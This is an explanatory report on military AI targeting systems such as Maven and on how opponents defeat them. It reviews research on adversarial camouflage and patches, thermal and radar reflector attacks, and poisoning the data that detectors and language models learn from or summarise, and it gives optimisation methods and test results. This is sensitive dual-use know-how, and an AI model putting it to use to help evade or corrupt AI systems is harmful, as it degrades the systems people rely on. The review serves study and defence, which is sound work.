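# How opponents adapt to AI intelligence systems: camouflage, changed behaviour and counter-AI

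## What is an AI intelligence system, and where can an opponent interfere?

An AI intelligence system is a chain of sensors, models and people that turns collected data into an assessment of what an opponent has, does or intends. The sensors may be satellites, drones, radars or radio receivers. The models are programs that have learned from examples to mark objects in images, find patterns in activity or summarise text. People choose what to look for, check some of the output and decide what to believe. Armed forces build such systems because they collect far more data than their people can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite imaging company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's pictures, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

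People under observation can respond with denial, which hides the truth from an observer, or deception, which leads the observer to believe something false. Both are much older than AI. In the First World War the Allies painted their ships in patterns later known as dazzle camouflage, partly to conceal them and partly, as the U.S. Naval Institute explains, to make it hard for a submarine captain to judge which way a ship was pointing and so where to aim. In the Second World War each side built devices to defeat the other's radio and radar equipment. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the research institute RAND, concludes that success depended on how fast a side noticed that the enemy had defeated a device, withdrew it and issued a new one.

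### Systems in use

The best-documented system is the US Maven Smart System, which is built by the software company Palantir and grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to apply AI to drone video. Maven combines many data feeds on one map. In 2024, the command responsible for the Middle East had 179 data sources in it. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target in satellite images or drone video, and a user can confirm the label, compare the weapons within reach and order a strike from the same screen. All US combatant commands use Maven, and commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now get them in minutes with the detections already marked, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the number of users has doubled from about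 50,000 in January 2026, and that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran.

Ukraine has a different arrangement, which an American officer who served with the support mission there describes in Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*. An AI platform called Avengers scans drone video in the background and flags probable vehicles. A person checks the flagged video, classifies the object only as far as the picture allows, perhaps as "car" or "howitzer", and publishes it to a shared map called Delta. Each entry includes its coordinates, time, image and source so that others can correct it. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that, according to Ukraine's defence ministry, the detection system trained with Avengers processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of targets.

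In some cases no person handles the product. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery and runs the image-recognition side of Maven, began circulating reports labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The agency's director, quoted in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* (2025), said the label shows whether a machine analysed the image, distributed the result or did both. Russia, China and Israel are adopting their own AI decision-support systems, according to *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026).

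### From sensor to assessment

The search for Iran's missile launchers in 2026 illustrates the work involved. Iran fires its ballistic missiles from trucks up to 20 metres long, which the United States and Israel set out to destroy when they attacked on 28 February. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran’s ballistic missile crews* (2026) describes crews who prepared their missiles inside mountain tunnels, drove out, fired and raced back under cover. They might need only ten minutes in the open at a prepared site, but launching from a roadside could add up to thirty more. The article covers the crews and the sensors but not the software, so the software steps described here come from published accounts of Maven and of research systems.

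The chain begins with the sensors. Drones watched the tunnel mouths and satellites watched the country. A camera records only what is in its line of sight, so a launcher in a barn or under a bridge may not appear in any image. When a missile fires, its heat plume reveals the launch site, and satellites pass on the coordinates. Other instruments cover some of what cameras miss. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from radio echoes and works at night and through cloud. Signals intelligence collects emissions from radios and radars.

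The next part is the detector, a model that marks objects in an image or signal and gives each a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Developers train it on labelled examples until it gives high scores to launchers and low scores to everything else. In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (2020), Cannaday, Davis and colleagues built detectors to find Chinese air-defence sites in satellite images. They divided images of about 90,000 square kilometres of coast into 19.7 million overlapping squares and scored each one.

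A high score on one picture is weak evidence, so the system combines it with other evidence. Cannaday and colleagues ran further detectors around each candidate site to look for launch pads, missiles, launch vehicles and groups of vehicles. A clearing with pads and launch vehicles is a better candidate than a clearing alone. Systems can also combine evidence from different instruments. On Ukraine's shared map, an electronic-warfare team may recognise a transmitter that a video analyst cannot, and the map keeps both observations attached to the same object. In the Iran war, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

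Detections collected over days can also show a pattern of activity that no single picture can. Launchers need new missiles, and the supply trucks that went back and forth between Iranian bases and smaller stores gave clues to where the launchers were. A former chief technology officer for Maven at the geospatial agency told the journalist Katrina Manson that large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and produce text, can identify patterns over time in thousands of detections.

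Language models also write summaries. Maven includes a tool for working on documents that users upload and assistants that answer questions in ordinary language. In the launcher search, such a model might condense a week of detections, intercepts and field reports into a page. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check the results was eroding.

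At the end of the chain, an analyst has to judge what the material means, such as whether an object is a launcher and how many launchers Iran has left. Israel claimed to have destroyed more than 300, and outside analysts thought that 100 to 200 might remain, but no reliable figure existed for the total. The judgement can also involve little more than clicking to approve. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on Maven, describes one officer approving the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession ("Accept. Accept. Accept.").

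### Scores, thresholds and errors

Someone has to set a detector's threshold, the score above which the system reports an object. Suppose a system that looks for launchers gives a score of 0.95 to a launcher in the open, 0.60 to a launcher half under netting and 0.70 to a fuel tanker. With the threshold at 0.50, the system finds both launchers but also raises a false alarm by reporting the tanker as a launcher. Raising the threshold to 0.80 removes the false alarm, but the system then misses the launcher under the netting. No threshold gets all three right, because the tanker scores higher than the netted launcher. Only a better model or a second source of evidence can separate them.

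Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. People searching for something rare and dangerous usually prefer false alarms to misses, but over a large area false alarms add up. Cannaday and colleagues calculate that a detector with 99% accuracy would make 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres. Nearly all of these would be false alarms, since nearly every square is empty. Human reviewers tire of them and come to distrust the system. Still, checking a list of doubtful candidates is much quicker than searching a whole coastline. In an earlier search of the same area, reviewers went through about 2,100 candidates in roughly 42 minutes, 81 times faster than a search by eye.

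The coast held 16 known missile sites. The counts below come from four ways of searching for them.

| Method (Cannaday and colleagues) | Sites found | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector for whole sites only | 16 | 0 | 338 |
| With component detectors, using counts of clustered detections | 16 | 0 | 39 |
| With component detectors, using counts of single detections | 15 | 1 | 11 |
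| With component detectors, single detections and expert rules | 13 | 3 | 8 |

The rows differ in method as well as threshold, so they do not show the effect of changing a single setting. Adding evidence about components cut false alarms from 338 to 39 without losing any sites. Reducing them from 39 to 11 lost one site, and reducing them from 11 to 8 lost two more. With only 16 sites, one more or fewer changes the result noticeably. The sites were also fixed installations, which give a detector much more evidence than a single truck under a bridge.

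These counts hold only for data like the test data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives, and it can make a good detector inaccurate without any visible fault. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 article in Defense One, describes an experimental program that had learned to find a single surface-to-surface missile seen at a slant. Testers then gave it images from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. The program was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. The high confidence troubled the general who described the test more than the low accuracy did. A model's confidence score is a product of its training, and it can stay high when the data change and accuracy falls.

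Field figures need the same care. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. The models have changed since then. The Ukrainian figure of 70% is newer, but the Modern War Institute article gives it as a share of the equipment visible in the processed video, so a tank that no camera recorded does not count as a miss. The figure also leaves out false alarms.

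### Where an opponent can act

An opponent can interfere at every step of this chain. It can do so in four ways: by changing its appearance, changing its behaviour, corrupting data or attacking the AI itself.

Opponents can interfere with the sensor and the detector by changing how their equipment looks. Iranian crews put launchers in barns and thickets, and Russian crews in Ukraine have painted stripes on trucks. Zhang and colleagues distinguish camouflage and concealment, which are meant to cause misses, from decoys, which are meant to cause false alarms. In the scenario they study, people review every positive detection, so large numbers of decoys use up the reviewers' time, and the defender may eventually have to ignore the system.

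Changed behaviour interferes with the system's search for patterns. Iran spread some of its launchers around the countryside and trained crews to operate largely on their own, so there was less regular traffic to follow. Dispersal changes where a launcher is, when it moves and what moves with it, but not how it looks in a photograph. The need for resupply limits this tactic, because a launcher cut off from its supply trucks soon runs out of missiles.

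An opponent can also corrupt data without touching a launcher or a sensor, by planting false material in the examples a detector learns from or in the reports and web pages a language model later summarises. Bresnick and Probasco argue that the spread of AI analysis based on large amounts of data makes this a possible military strategy.

The last kind is an attack on the AI itself, whether on the model, the network that carries its inputs or the computers that run it. Zhang and colleagues doubt one version that is common in academic work, in which the attacker alters an image after the sensor has recorded it. The attacker must first break into the defender's network, and could then do more damage in other ways. Computing power may be an easier target. A senior Pentagon official quoted by Harper called the supply of secure computing one of the department's biggest challenges, and Chinese military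 writers discuss attacks on an enemy's computing power as well as on its data and algorithms.

Counter-AI is a general term for actions meant to deceive, degrade or disable an opponent's AI through its data, models or computing power. Because the definition depends on intent, it doesn't cover every action that hinders AI. A crew that parks a launcher under a barn roof hides it from both AI models and human observers, but may not have been thinking about AI.

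Many errors occur without any interference from an opponent. By Kraus's account, Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time, and the Air Force program failed because of a new camera angle. On the first day of the Iran war, a missile hit a school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Air Force Times reports, citing sources briefed on the preliminary findings, that the US command had drawn up the coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school.

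To an analyst, an error caused by an opponent can look exactly like one the system made on its own. A launcher missed because of cloud and one missed because of netting are both absent from the map. But cloud covers important and unimportant vehicles alike, while an opponent will use its best camouflage on whatever it most wants to keep. A detector's average test score may therefore overstate how well it finds the objects that matter most. The remedies also differ, because cloud clears and engineers can collect more pictures from a new angle, but an opponent who learns that the defender has retrained the model can change the netting again.

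## How can an object's appearance fool a recognition model?

Because recognition models learn from labelled examples, opponents can fool them by making an object look unlike anything in the examples, or by covering it with a pattern that a computer has calculated to lower the model's score. Researchers call such a pattern adversarial camouflage. An adversarial patch is adversarial camouflage that occupies one printed area on or near the object. Unlike ordinary camouflage, which hides an object from human eyes, adversarial camouflage can be brightly coloured and easy to see.

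### Unfamiliar objects

A crew that changes a vehicle's outline or colour deliberately causes distribution shift. The detector has learned to associate certain outlines, shadows and colours with vehicles, so it may give a low score to a vehicle without them. The crew needs no computer or knowledge of the model, but it cannot tell in advance how well the change will work. Random colours alone seem to do little.

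In *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Vehicle Detection in Synthetic Overhead Imagery* (2024), Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues covered cars in computer-generated overhead images with random patterns. They then counted how many of the cars that three detectors had previously found were now missed. In simple images, made with the same program as the detectors' training images, the random patterns hid 1% to 4% of these cars. In more realistic images from another program, they hid 16% to 20%, possibly because the detectors had not trained on images of that kind. Patterns that a computer had optimised without restrictions hid 96% of the cars in the simple images and 70% in the realistic ones.

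Changing the car's shape also had a large effect. Attachments as deep as 40% of the car's width hid 90% of the cars in the simple images and 79% in the realistic ones. However, a computer had chosen those shapes too, and the study describes such a vehicle as expensive to produce and difficult to operate.

### Why a calculated pattern works

A person can still recognise an aircraft with a coloured sheet on its wing, but a pattern on the sheet can fool a detector. The detector calculates its score by multiplying the pixel values by numbers called weights and combining the results over many layers. Training adjusts the weights until the scores are right for the training images, but it does little to control the scores for images very unlike them. Some of those images contain patterns that sharply lower the score, and a computer can search for such patterns.

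*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of how small changes to an image can fool a model. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, all between 0 and 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, then adds up the results. Changing one pixel by 0.02 moves the sum by only 0.0002. Changing every pixel by 0.02, each in the direction that lowers the sum, moves it by 2, although a person would hardly notice the difference. A patch that covers 1% of the image contains only 100 pixels, but it can change each by up to 1 and so move the sum by up to 1. Human vision does not compute the same sums, so the pattern does not push a person towards the same mistake. Real detectors are more complicated than a single sum, and researchers have proposed other explanations.

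### How researchers compute a pattern

Most of the published work uses the same basic method. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, used it to hide aircraft from a detector that searches aerial images. They began with a patch of random colours and about 2,200 aerial images in which people had marked the aircraft. A program pasted the patch onto every aircraft in a batch of images and ran the detector on them. For each pixel of the patch, the program then worked out which change of colour would lower the detector's score, and changed the pixel slightly in that direction. It repeated this for each batch and went through the whole collection 200 times, which took about 30 hours on one graphics card.

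In this method, a program adjusts part of the image while the detector's weights stay the same. This reverses the training procedure, in which a program adjusts the weights and leaves the images unchanged.

A low score is not enough if nobody can print the pattern or if a camera cannot record it. The program therefore minimises an objective with three terms. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, write it in this form, where *P* is the patch:

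*L*(*P*) = max *S* + *δ* · NPS(*P*) + *γ* · TV(*P*)

- **max *S*** is the highest object score in the image. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes for the same car, and it reports the car if any one of them scores above the detection threshold. A patch that lowered only the average could leave one box above the threshold, so the program works on the highest.
- **NPS(*P*)** is the non-printability score. It measures how far the patch's colours are from colours that a printer can produce. Screens can show some bright colours that inks cannot.
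- **TV(*P*)** is the total variation, which adds up the differences in colour between neighbouring pixels. It is low for a patch with broad areas of colour and high for fine speckle. A distant camera blends fine speckle into a single colour, so a pattern that depended on it would disappear.

The numbers *δ* and *γ* set the weights of the two penalties. Suppose one patch brings the highest score down to 0.10 but has weighted penalties of 0.05 for its colours and 0.30 for its speckle, a total of 0.45. Another patch brings the score down only to 0.20 but has penalties of 0.02 and 0.08, a total of 0.30. The program selects the second patch because its total is lower. That patch is less effective on a screen, but more of its effect is likely to survive printing and photography.

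### Why the program varies angle, size and light

A patch optimised for one photograph may fail on the next because the object has turned, the camera has moved or the light has changed. Researchers therefore randomly vary the patch's angle, size, brightness and contrast each time the program pastes it onto an image, and minimise the average objective over all these variations. This is called expectation over transformation. Adhikari and colleagues rotated their patches through a full circle, because an aircraft seen from above can point in any direction, and the finished patches had mostly circular designs.

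Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, designed clothing patterns to hide people from drones and tested them on computer-generated figures. The detector missed the person in 93% of cases when the program varied the size of the figure during optimisation, and in 59% when it did not.

It is less clear whether simulating weather during training improves the patches. Woo and Lee added rain, snow, fog and changes of light to some of their training runs and concluded that this did not help. Their main measure was the average fall in the object score. In digital tests, a roof patch optimised without weather lowered that score by an average of 73%, against 54% for one optimised with weather. But the patch optimised with weather reduced the detector's overall accuracy slightly more. The two measures differ because a large average fall in score does not always take an object below the detection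 threshold.

### White-box and black-box attacks

The method described above is a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's internals, including the weights needed to calculate how each pixel affects the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know these internals. Armed forces keep their detectors secret, so an opponent would usually have to optimise a pattern against a substitute model and hope that it also worked on the real one. An attack transfers if it works on a different model from the one it was designed on, or if it was designed on a computer and works in the physical world.

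Patterns often transfer between models because detectors that learn from similar pictures rely on similar features, but the effect can be much weaker on the new model. In digital tests by Yan and colleagues, a pattern optimised on the detector Faster R-CNN made that detector miss 93% of people. The same pattern made YOLOv8 miss 66% and YOLOv3 miss 40%. Both belong to a widely used family of fast detectors. A pattern optimised on YOLOv8 made that detector miss 67% of people, but the closely related YOLOv9 missed only 14%. An attacker can improve the odds by optimising against several detectors at once, as Yeghiazaryan and colleagues did, but cannot measure the result on a detector they have no access to.

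### Hiding objects and creating false ones

If the program raises the score instead of lowering it, the same method can produce a pattern that a detector reports as an object, causing a false alarm. This requires only one box above the threshold, whereas a pattern that hides an object has to keep every box below it in nearly every image, because one detection may be enough to alert a reviewer. However, the false object may then go to a person, who would probably recognise a printed sheet on the ground. Adhikari and colleagues point out that the operator never receives an object that the detector has missed.

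A pattern can also make a model mislabel an object. In 2019 Aurdal and colleagues designed patches that made a classifier label military ships as civilian in simulation. A classifier is a model that names the object in a picture without having to find it. Most research on vehicles and people concerns hiding them, and there is much less evidence on how well patterns create false military objects.

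### From stickers to aircraft

Szegedy and colleagues discovered in 2013 that they could make classifiers mislabel an image by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. This attack required control of the image file. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown and colleagues, 2017) showed that a printed sticker could also change the label a classifier gave to a scene. The patch was conspicuous, but it did not have to be adjusted to each scene.

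Athalye and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced a method called expectation over transformation to handle changes of viewpoint. They 3D-printed a small turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from many angles. Thys and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras*, targeted detectors rather than classifiers. In a physical test, the YOLOv2 detector failed to detect a person who held the team's printed patch in front of their body. Other researchers soon printed similar patterns on clothing.

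Adhikari and colleagues extended the work of Thys and colleagues from people to aircraft seen from above. They tested their patches by digitally inserting them into about 850 aerial images. Any patch hides part of an aircraft, so they compared each optimised patch with a patch of random colours in the same place. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

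| Patch (Adhikari and colleagues, digital test) | Average precision, random colours | Average precision, optimised colours |
|---|---|---|
| On the aircraft, 20% of its width and length | 52 | 6 |
| On the aircraft, 10% of its width and length | 94 | 38 |
| Beside the aircraft, 20% of its width and length | 99 | 83 |

The patch that was 10% as wide and long as the aircraft took up only 1% of the box around it. A patch of that size with random colours had little effect, so nearly all of the effect came from the pattern. The larger patch reduced the detector's accuracy more, but about half of the loss came from covering the aircraft. Less colourful patches worked much less well, which is a drawback for the attacker because bright colours make a patch easier for people and patch-detection software to spot. Adhikari and colleagues expected a printed patch to have a similar effect but did not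 test one on a real aircraft. Woo and Lee later laid printed patches on full-size cars and found that the placement that worked best on the computer was not the best outdoors.

### Patterns that cover a whole vehicle

A flat patch on a vehicle's roof is of little use against a camera that sees the vehicle from the side, so more recent methods cover the whole vehicle in a pattern. To design the pattern, a program draws a three-dimensional model of the vehicle from many directions and traces how each point on its surface affects the detector's score.

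In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found two weaknesses in earlier versions of this method. A distant car takes up few pixels, so a distant view leads to adjustments at only scattered points on the pattern. Views from different sides can also require opposite changes, which cancel out. The researchers spread each adjustment to neighbouring points and removed the conflicting parts, which together reduced the average precision of YOLOv3 from 12 to 2 in simulation. Average precision was zero from 15 degrees above the horizon but still 13 at ground level, because the uncovered tyres helped the detector recognise the car.

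In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) focused on making the simulation more realistic. They reconstructed the scene from pictures and separated the colour of the car's surface from the light falling on it, so the program could try the same pattern in different light. They also made the program work more on the views in which the detector still found the car, because a pattern can do well on average and still fail completely in some views.

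Both groups optimised their patterns on YOLOv3 and then tested them on other detectors. The figures below are average precision in simulation, first for a plain car and then for the same car with the pattern.

| Detector | Type of attack | Liang and colleagues | Lou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | White-box | 90 → 2 | 53 → 2 |
| YOLOX | Black-box | 95 → 23 | 74 → 3 |
| Faster R-CNN | Black-box | 96 → 15 | 57 → 2 |
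| Mask R-CNN | Black-box | 98 → 28 | 63 → 6 |
| PVT | Black-box | 90 → 28 | 73 → 25 |
| DINO | Black-box | not tested | 90 → 74 |
| GLIP | Black-box | not tested | 94 → 67 |

The patterns transferred well to most of the conventional detectors. They had much less effect on DINO and GLIP, which Lou and colleagues describe as vision foundation models, large models designed for a wide range of tasks. Results against older detectors may therefore overstate how well the same pattern would work against a newer one. An attacker could optimise a pattern directly against a foundation model, which Lou and colleagues did not try.

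Lou and colleagues then printed their pattern on stickers and put them on a 1:24 scale model of a car. The average precision of YOLOv3 fell from 91 for the plain model to 28 with the pattern, compared with 2 in simulation. The pattern worked best in normal light, where average precision was 18, compared with 30 in strong light and 36 in low light. The scale-model test was white-box, so it doesn't show how well the printed pattern would work against an unknown detector. Liang and colleagues also tested a 1:24 model and found the camouflage less effective than in simulation.

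Neither experiment provides much evidence about recognition from a satellite or a high-flying drone. Lou and colleagues photographed their model car from 20 to 50 centimetres away, which corresponds to about 5 to 12 metres for a full-size car. Both groups were studying self-driving car safety and used detectors trained on everyday photographs. Liang and colleagues found that the average precision for a plain car had already fallen to 45 when the camera was 60 degrees above the horizon.

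### Patterns in ordinary camouflage colours

Unrestricted patterns tend to be garish, so a soldier wearing one might evade the detector but stand out to people. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a study from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes a way to avoid this. The designer picks a fixed set of colours, such as those of woodland or desert camouflage. The program scatters 256 points over the cloth, gives each point one of the colours, and fills the area around each point with its colour. It can then move the points but cannot change the colours. The result looks like the angular "splinter" camouflage that some armies have used.

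The tests were entirely digital. On computer-generated people, the detector's average precision was between 59 and 70 when their clothing carried random arrangements of the colours, and between 26 and 29 when it carried optimised arrangements of the same colours. The optimised patterns also worked on other detectors in the YOLO family, lowering average precision by 18 to 51 points, with a mean of 37. When the researchers instead pasted patches onto photographs of people, average precision fell by only 2 to 6 points, so much of the effect depended on covering all of the clothing.

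The pattern's effect also depended heavily on its exact colours. Replacing one set of camouflage colours with another removed nearly all the effect, even though the shapes stayed the same. Changing a single colour reduced the effect by up to 17 points. Dyes fade and uniforms get muddy in the field, and the study leaves printing and colour matching to future work.

Yeghiazaryan and colleagues studied the same problem for vehicles. When their program could choose any five colours, its patterns hid 93% of simulated cars in the simple images and 75% in the realistic ones, about as many as with unlimited colours. When it was limited to five colours from the landscape, the figures fell to 37% and 56%. The choice of colours therefore mattered far more than their number. To make the camouflage easier to apply and use, they also required it to consist of squares about 15 centimetres wide and to leave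 the windows clear. With these added requirements, the patterns hid 13% of the cars in the simple images and 45% in the realistic ones.

Yan and colleagues designed clothing patterns with a program that penalises colours that differ from common military ones but does not rule them out. They also printed the pattern on a shirt and trousers, filmed a wearer from a drone, and report that it still worked.

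### Infrared

A thermal infrared camera records the heat that a surface gives off instead of the light it reflects. A printed pattern at a uniform temperature is nearly invisible to it, while a warm engine still shows. To affect the image, an attacker has to change how much heat parts of the surface give off, which insulating material can do. Researchers have made clothing with patches of aerogel, a very light insulator, in a pattern that resembles a QR code, and the Fraunhofer study reports that it deceived thermal detectors even when the wearer moved. Paint can have a similar but weaker effect, because dark areas absorb more sunlight and become warmer than light ones.

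Some detectors combine a visible image with an infrared one, so that either can make up for a failure of the other. In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026) attacked such detectors in digital tests. They calculated a patch that looked like rust, mud or ordinary camouflage, and used a second model to estimate how its colours would appear in infrared. They then shifted the vehicle slightly in the infrared image but not in the visible one. The detector combines the two images as if objects were in the same position in both, so it combined the visible vehicle with infrared background.

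One such detector had an average precision of 88 on drone images of vehicles without an attack. A random patch reduced it to 85, the strongest earlier attack to 43, and the attack by Zhu and colleagues to 22. Moving the object raised the share of successful attacks from 44% to 60%.

This is evidence of a weakness in how the detector combines images, but only weak evidence for a new kind of camouflage. Zhu and colleagues moved the object by cutting it out of the infrared image, filling in the hole and pasting it back nearby, which no paint or fabric on a vehicle could do. They say the shift represents the mismatch that can arise when two cameras record a moving scene at slightly different times, but an opponent on the ground does not control that timing. They also estimated how the patch looks in infrared from paired pictures rather than from the physics of heat, and they report no physical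 test.

### Radar

Paint makes almost no difference to a synthetic aperture radar image, because the brightness of each point depends on the shape, material and angle of the surface that returned the radio echo. An attacker can add bright points with corner reflectors, which consist of three metal plates at right angles and send a radar pulse back the way it came. People find radar images hard to interpret and rely more on software to read them, so the attacker has less need to make the change look natural.

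In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated this attack by adding the calculated echo of each reflector to real radar images of ten types of vehicle, most of them military. The attacker knows the classifier and the radar's technical details but not the direction from which the radar will view the vehicle. A program therefore searched for a way to position and angle four reflectors on or near the vehicle that would fool the classifier from all sides.

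The four reflectors made the classifier misname 69% of the images it had previously named correctly. Four reflectors placed at random, also facing in four directions, produced an error rate of only 7%, so placement mattered much more than the presence of bright points. Using eight reflectors raised the error rate from 69% to 82%, and using three reduced it to 41%. If the attacker knew exactly where the radar would be, a single reflector produced an error rate of 99%. Reflectors positioned to fool one model sometimes fooled another. The effect was usually weaker on the second model, though in one case it was stronger (77%).

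These reflectors change the label the model gives a vehicle but do not hide it. The classifier receives an image already centred on a vehicle, and the reflectors add bright points to that image. A system that first searched a wide area for anything unusual might find the vehicle just as easily as without the reflectors, and an analyst would then receive a detection with the wrong label.

According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody has demonstrated an attack of this kind on a real radar system. Their simulation leaves out radar shadows and echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the hull. It also allows the program to put a reflector where it would block a sensor or a moving part. The calculated positions depend on the vehicle's surroundings, so a crew that moved the vehicle might have to remount and realign the reflectors.

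## Does adversarial camouflage work outside the laboratory?

Printed patterns have lowered detectors' scores outdoors, but usually by less than in digital tests, and in one trial they had no visible effect. Trials with full-size vehicles are rare because they require a drone or a tall building, permission to fly and a new print for every change of design. Many researchers, including Liang and colleagues, have therefore tested scale models instead. Two teams that filmed real vehicles from above reached opposite conclusions.

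### A failed trial in the Mojave Desert

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, tested printed patches on a desert property in California, with a Jeep as the target. They attacked four versions of the detector Faster R-CNN. One was trained only on everyday photographs and could hardly detect vehicles from above. The other three were trained further on images from satellites, aircraft or a low-flying drone. For each version, the researchers computed patches that maximized the detector's errors. In digital tests, these patches worked mainly as decoys. The detector reported many false objects on the patch and sometimes missed real ones nearby.

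The larger patch reduced the drone-trained detector's average precision from 0.71 to 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1. A patch of random colours left it at 0.71, so the pattern caused the fall. But recall, the share of real vehicles the detector finds, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The patch mainly caused many false alarms, which would waste a reviewer's time without hiding the vehicles. The aircraft-trained detector did miss the vehicles, with recall falling from 0.62 to 0.01, although random colours alone reduced it to 0.38.

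For the outdoor test, the team fixed printed patches about 1.2 metres square to the Jeep's roof and laid others on the ground along its route. A drone followed the Jeep, mostly at a height of about 120 metres, and recorded 22 video sequences. The researchers found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. The patches attracted no false detections, and the detector still found the Jeep.

The team then looked for the cause. When they photographed the printed patches close up with a phone, the detector again reported many false objects, so printing had not destroyed the pattern. A patch pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked, so the desert background was not the cause. The remaining possible causes were differences in size and light. Shrinking a digital patch to 89.5% of its original size removed its effect completely, as did resizing the background instead. The size mismatch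 outdoors was far greater. In the satellite images used to design some of the patches, each pixel covers 30 centimetres, so a patch 160 pixels wide corresponds to 48 metres of ground. The printed sheet was about 40 times smaller.

This trial does not show that every patch would fail. Hartnett and colleagues used one attack method, and they left out random changes of size, angle and light for all but one patch. For that patch they varied only the size, between half and double, and saw no improvement. Their detectors were each trained for only one to eight hours, with no footage from the test site. The detector trained on satellite images had an average precision of only 0.05 on its own test images, compared with 0.28 for the winner of a public competition on the same data. The researchers suspected that an attacker with far more resources would still struggle, but they described this as conjecture.

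### A street and a car park

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) had more success in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They filmed a side street from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. Their white-box attack targeted YOLOv3, a detector released in 2018, which they had trained to find cars from above.

The team also knew the locations in advance. They took 780 training photographs of the street and 500 of the car park, and optimised the patches for each place using photographs of that place. The program used the three-term objective and the random variations described earlier. The finished roof patch was a paper sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. A second design was three paper strips on the ground around the car, so a driver could park between them without altering the vehicle.

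The researchers divided the car's average score with the patch by its average score without it. A result of 0.25 means that a quarter of the original score remained.

| Roof patches (Du and colleagues, outdoor trial) | Parked in sun | Parked in shade | Moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, grey car | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Street, white car | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Car park, grey car | 0.51 | not tested | not tested |
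| Car park, white car | 0.75 | not tested | not tested |
| Car park, blue car | not tested | 0.21 | not tested |

The effect was strong and fairly steady on the street but varied widely in the car park. The white car in the sun kept 29% of its score on the street and 75% in the car park. The height, the background and the patch all differed between the two sites, so the trial cannot show which of them mattered.

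The strips reduced the score to 0.43 of its original value for the grey car and 0.75 for the white one, although they had worked better than the roof patches in digital tests. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips' effect depends on their exact position relative to the car, whereas a roof patch moves with it.

Woo and Lee report the same range of 0.20 to 0.34 for roof patches on the street, but they are repeating an earlier result. Their table of outdoor results credits Du and colleagues, and its figures and frame totals match those in the earlier paper. The two papers therefore report two sets of digital tests but only one outdoor trial.

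### When a lower score becomes a miss

A patch can lower a car's score substantially without hiding it. Suppose the detection threshold is 0.5 and a car scores 0.8 without a patch. A patch that cuts the score to a quarter, 0.20, hides the car from the system, but one that cuts it to three quarters, 0.60, does not.

Both outcomes fall within the range that Du and colleagues measured. In their example images from the car park, cars without patches score above 0.9. From a starting score of 0.9, the white car's ratio of 0.75 would give about 0.67, well above the threshold, while the grey car's ratio of 0.51 would give 0.46, just below it. A defender who lowered the threshold to 0.4 would detect the grey car again but would also get more false alarms elsewhere.

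Averages over a video can also mislead. A car with an average score of 0.20 may have scored 0.20 in every frame, in which case the system would never report it. Or it may have scored 0.8 in a quarter of the frames and zero in the rest. At the 25 frames a second that Du and colleagues recorded, the system would then detect it about six times a second. They therefore also measured how often the detector found each car at different thresholds, and those results also varied from car to car.

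### How much of the effect comes from the pattern?

Woo and Lee compared optimised patches with random ones of the same size, as Adhikari and colleagues did in their aircraft tests. Woo and Lee made the comparison digitally, on images of the same street.

| Average precision (Woo and Lee, digital test) | No patch | Random colours | Optimised colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on the roof | 56 | 20 | 6 |
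| Three strips around the car | 56 | 27 | 7 |
| Strips on two sides of the car | 56 | 40 | 11 |

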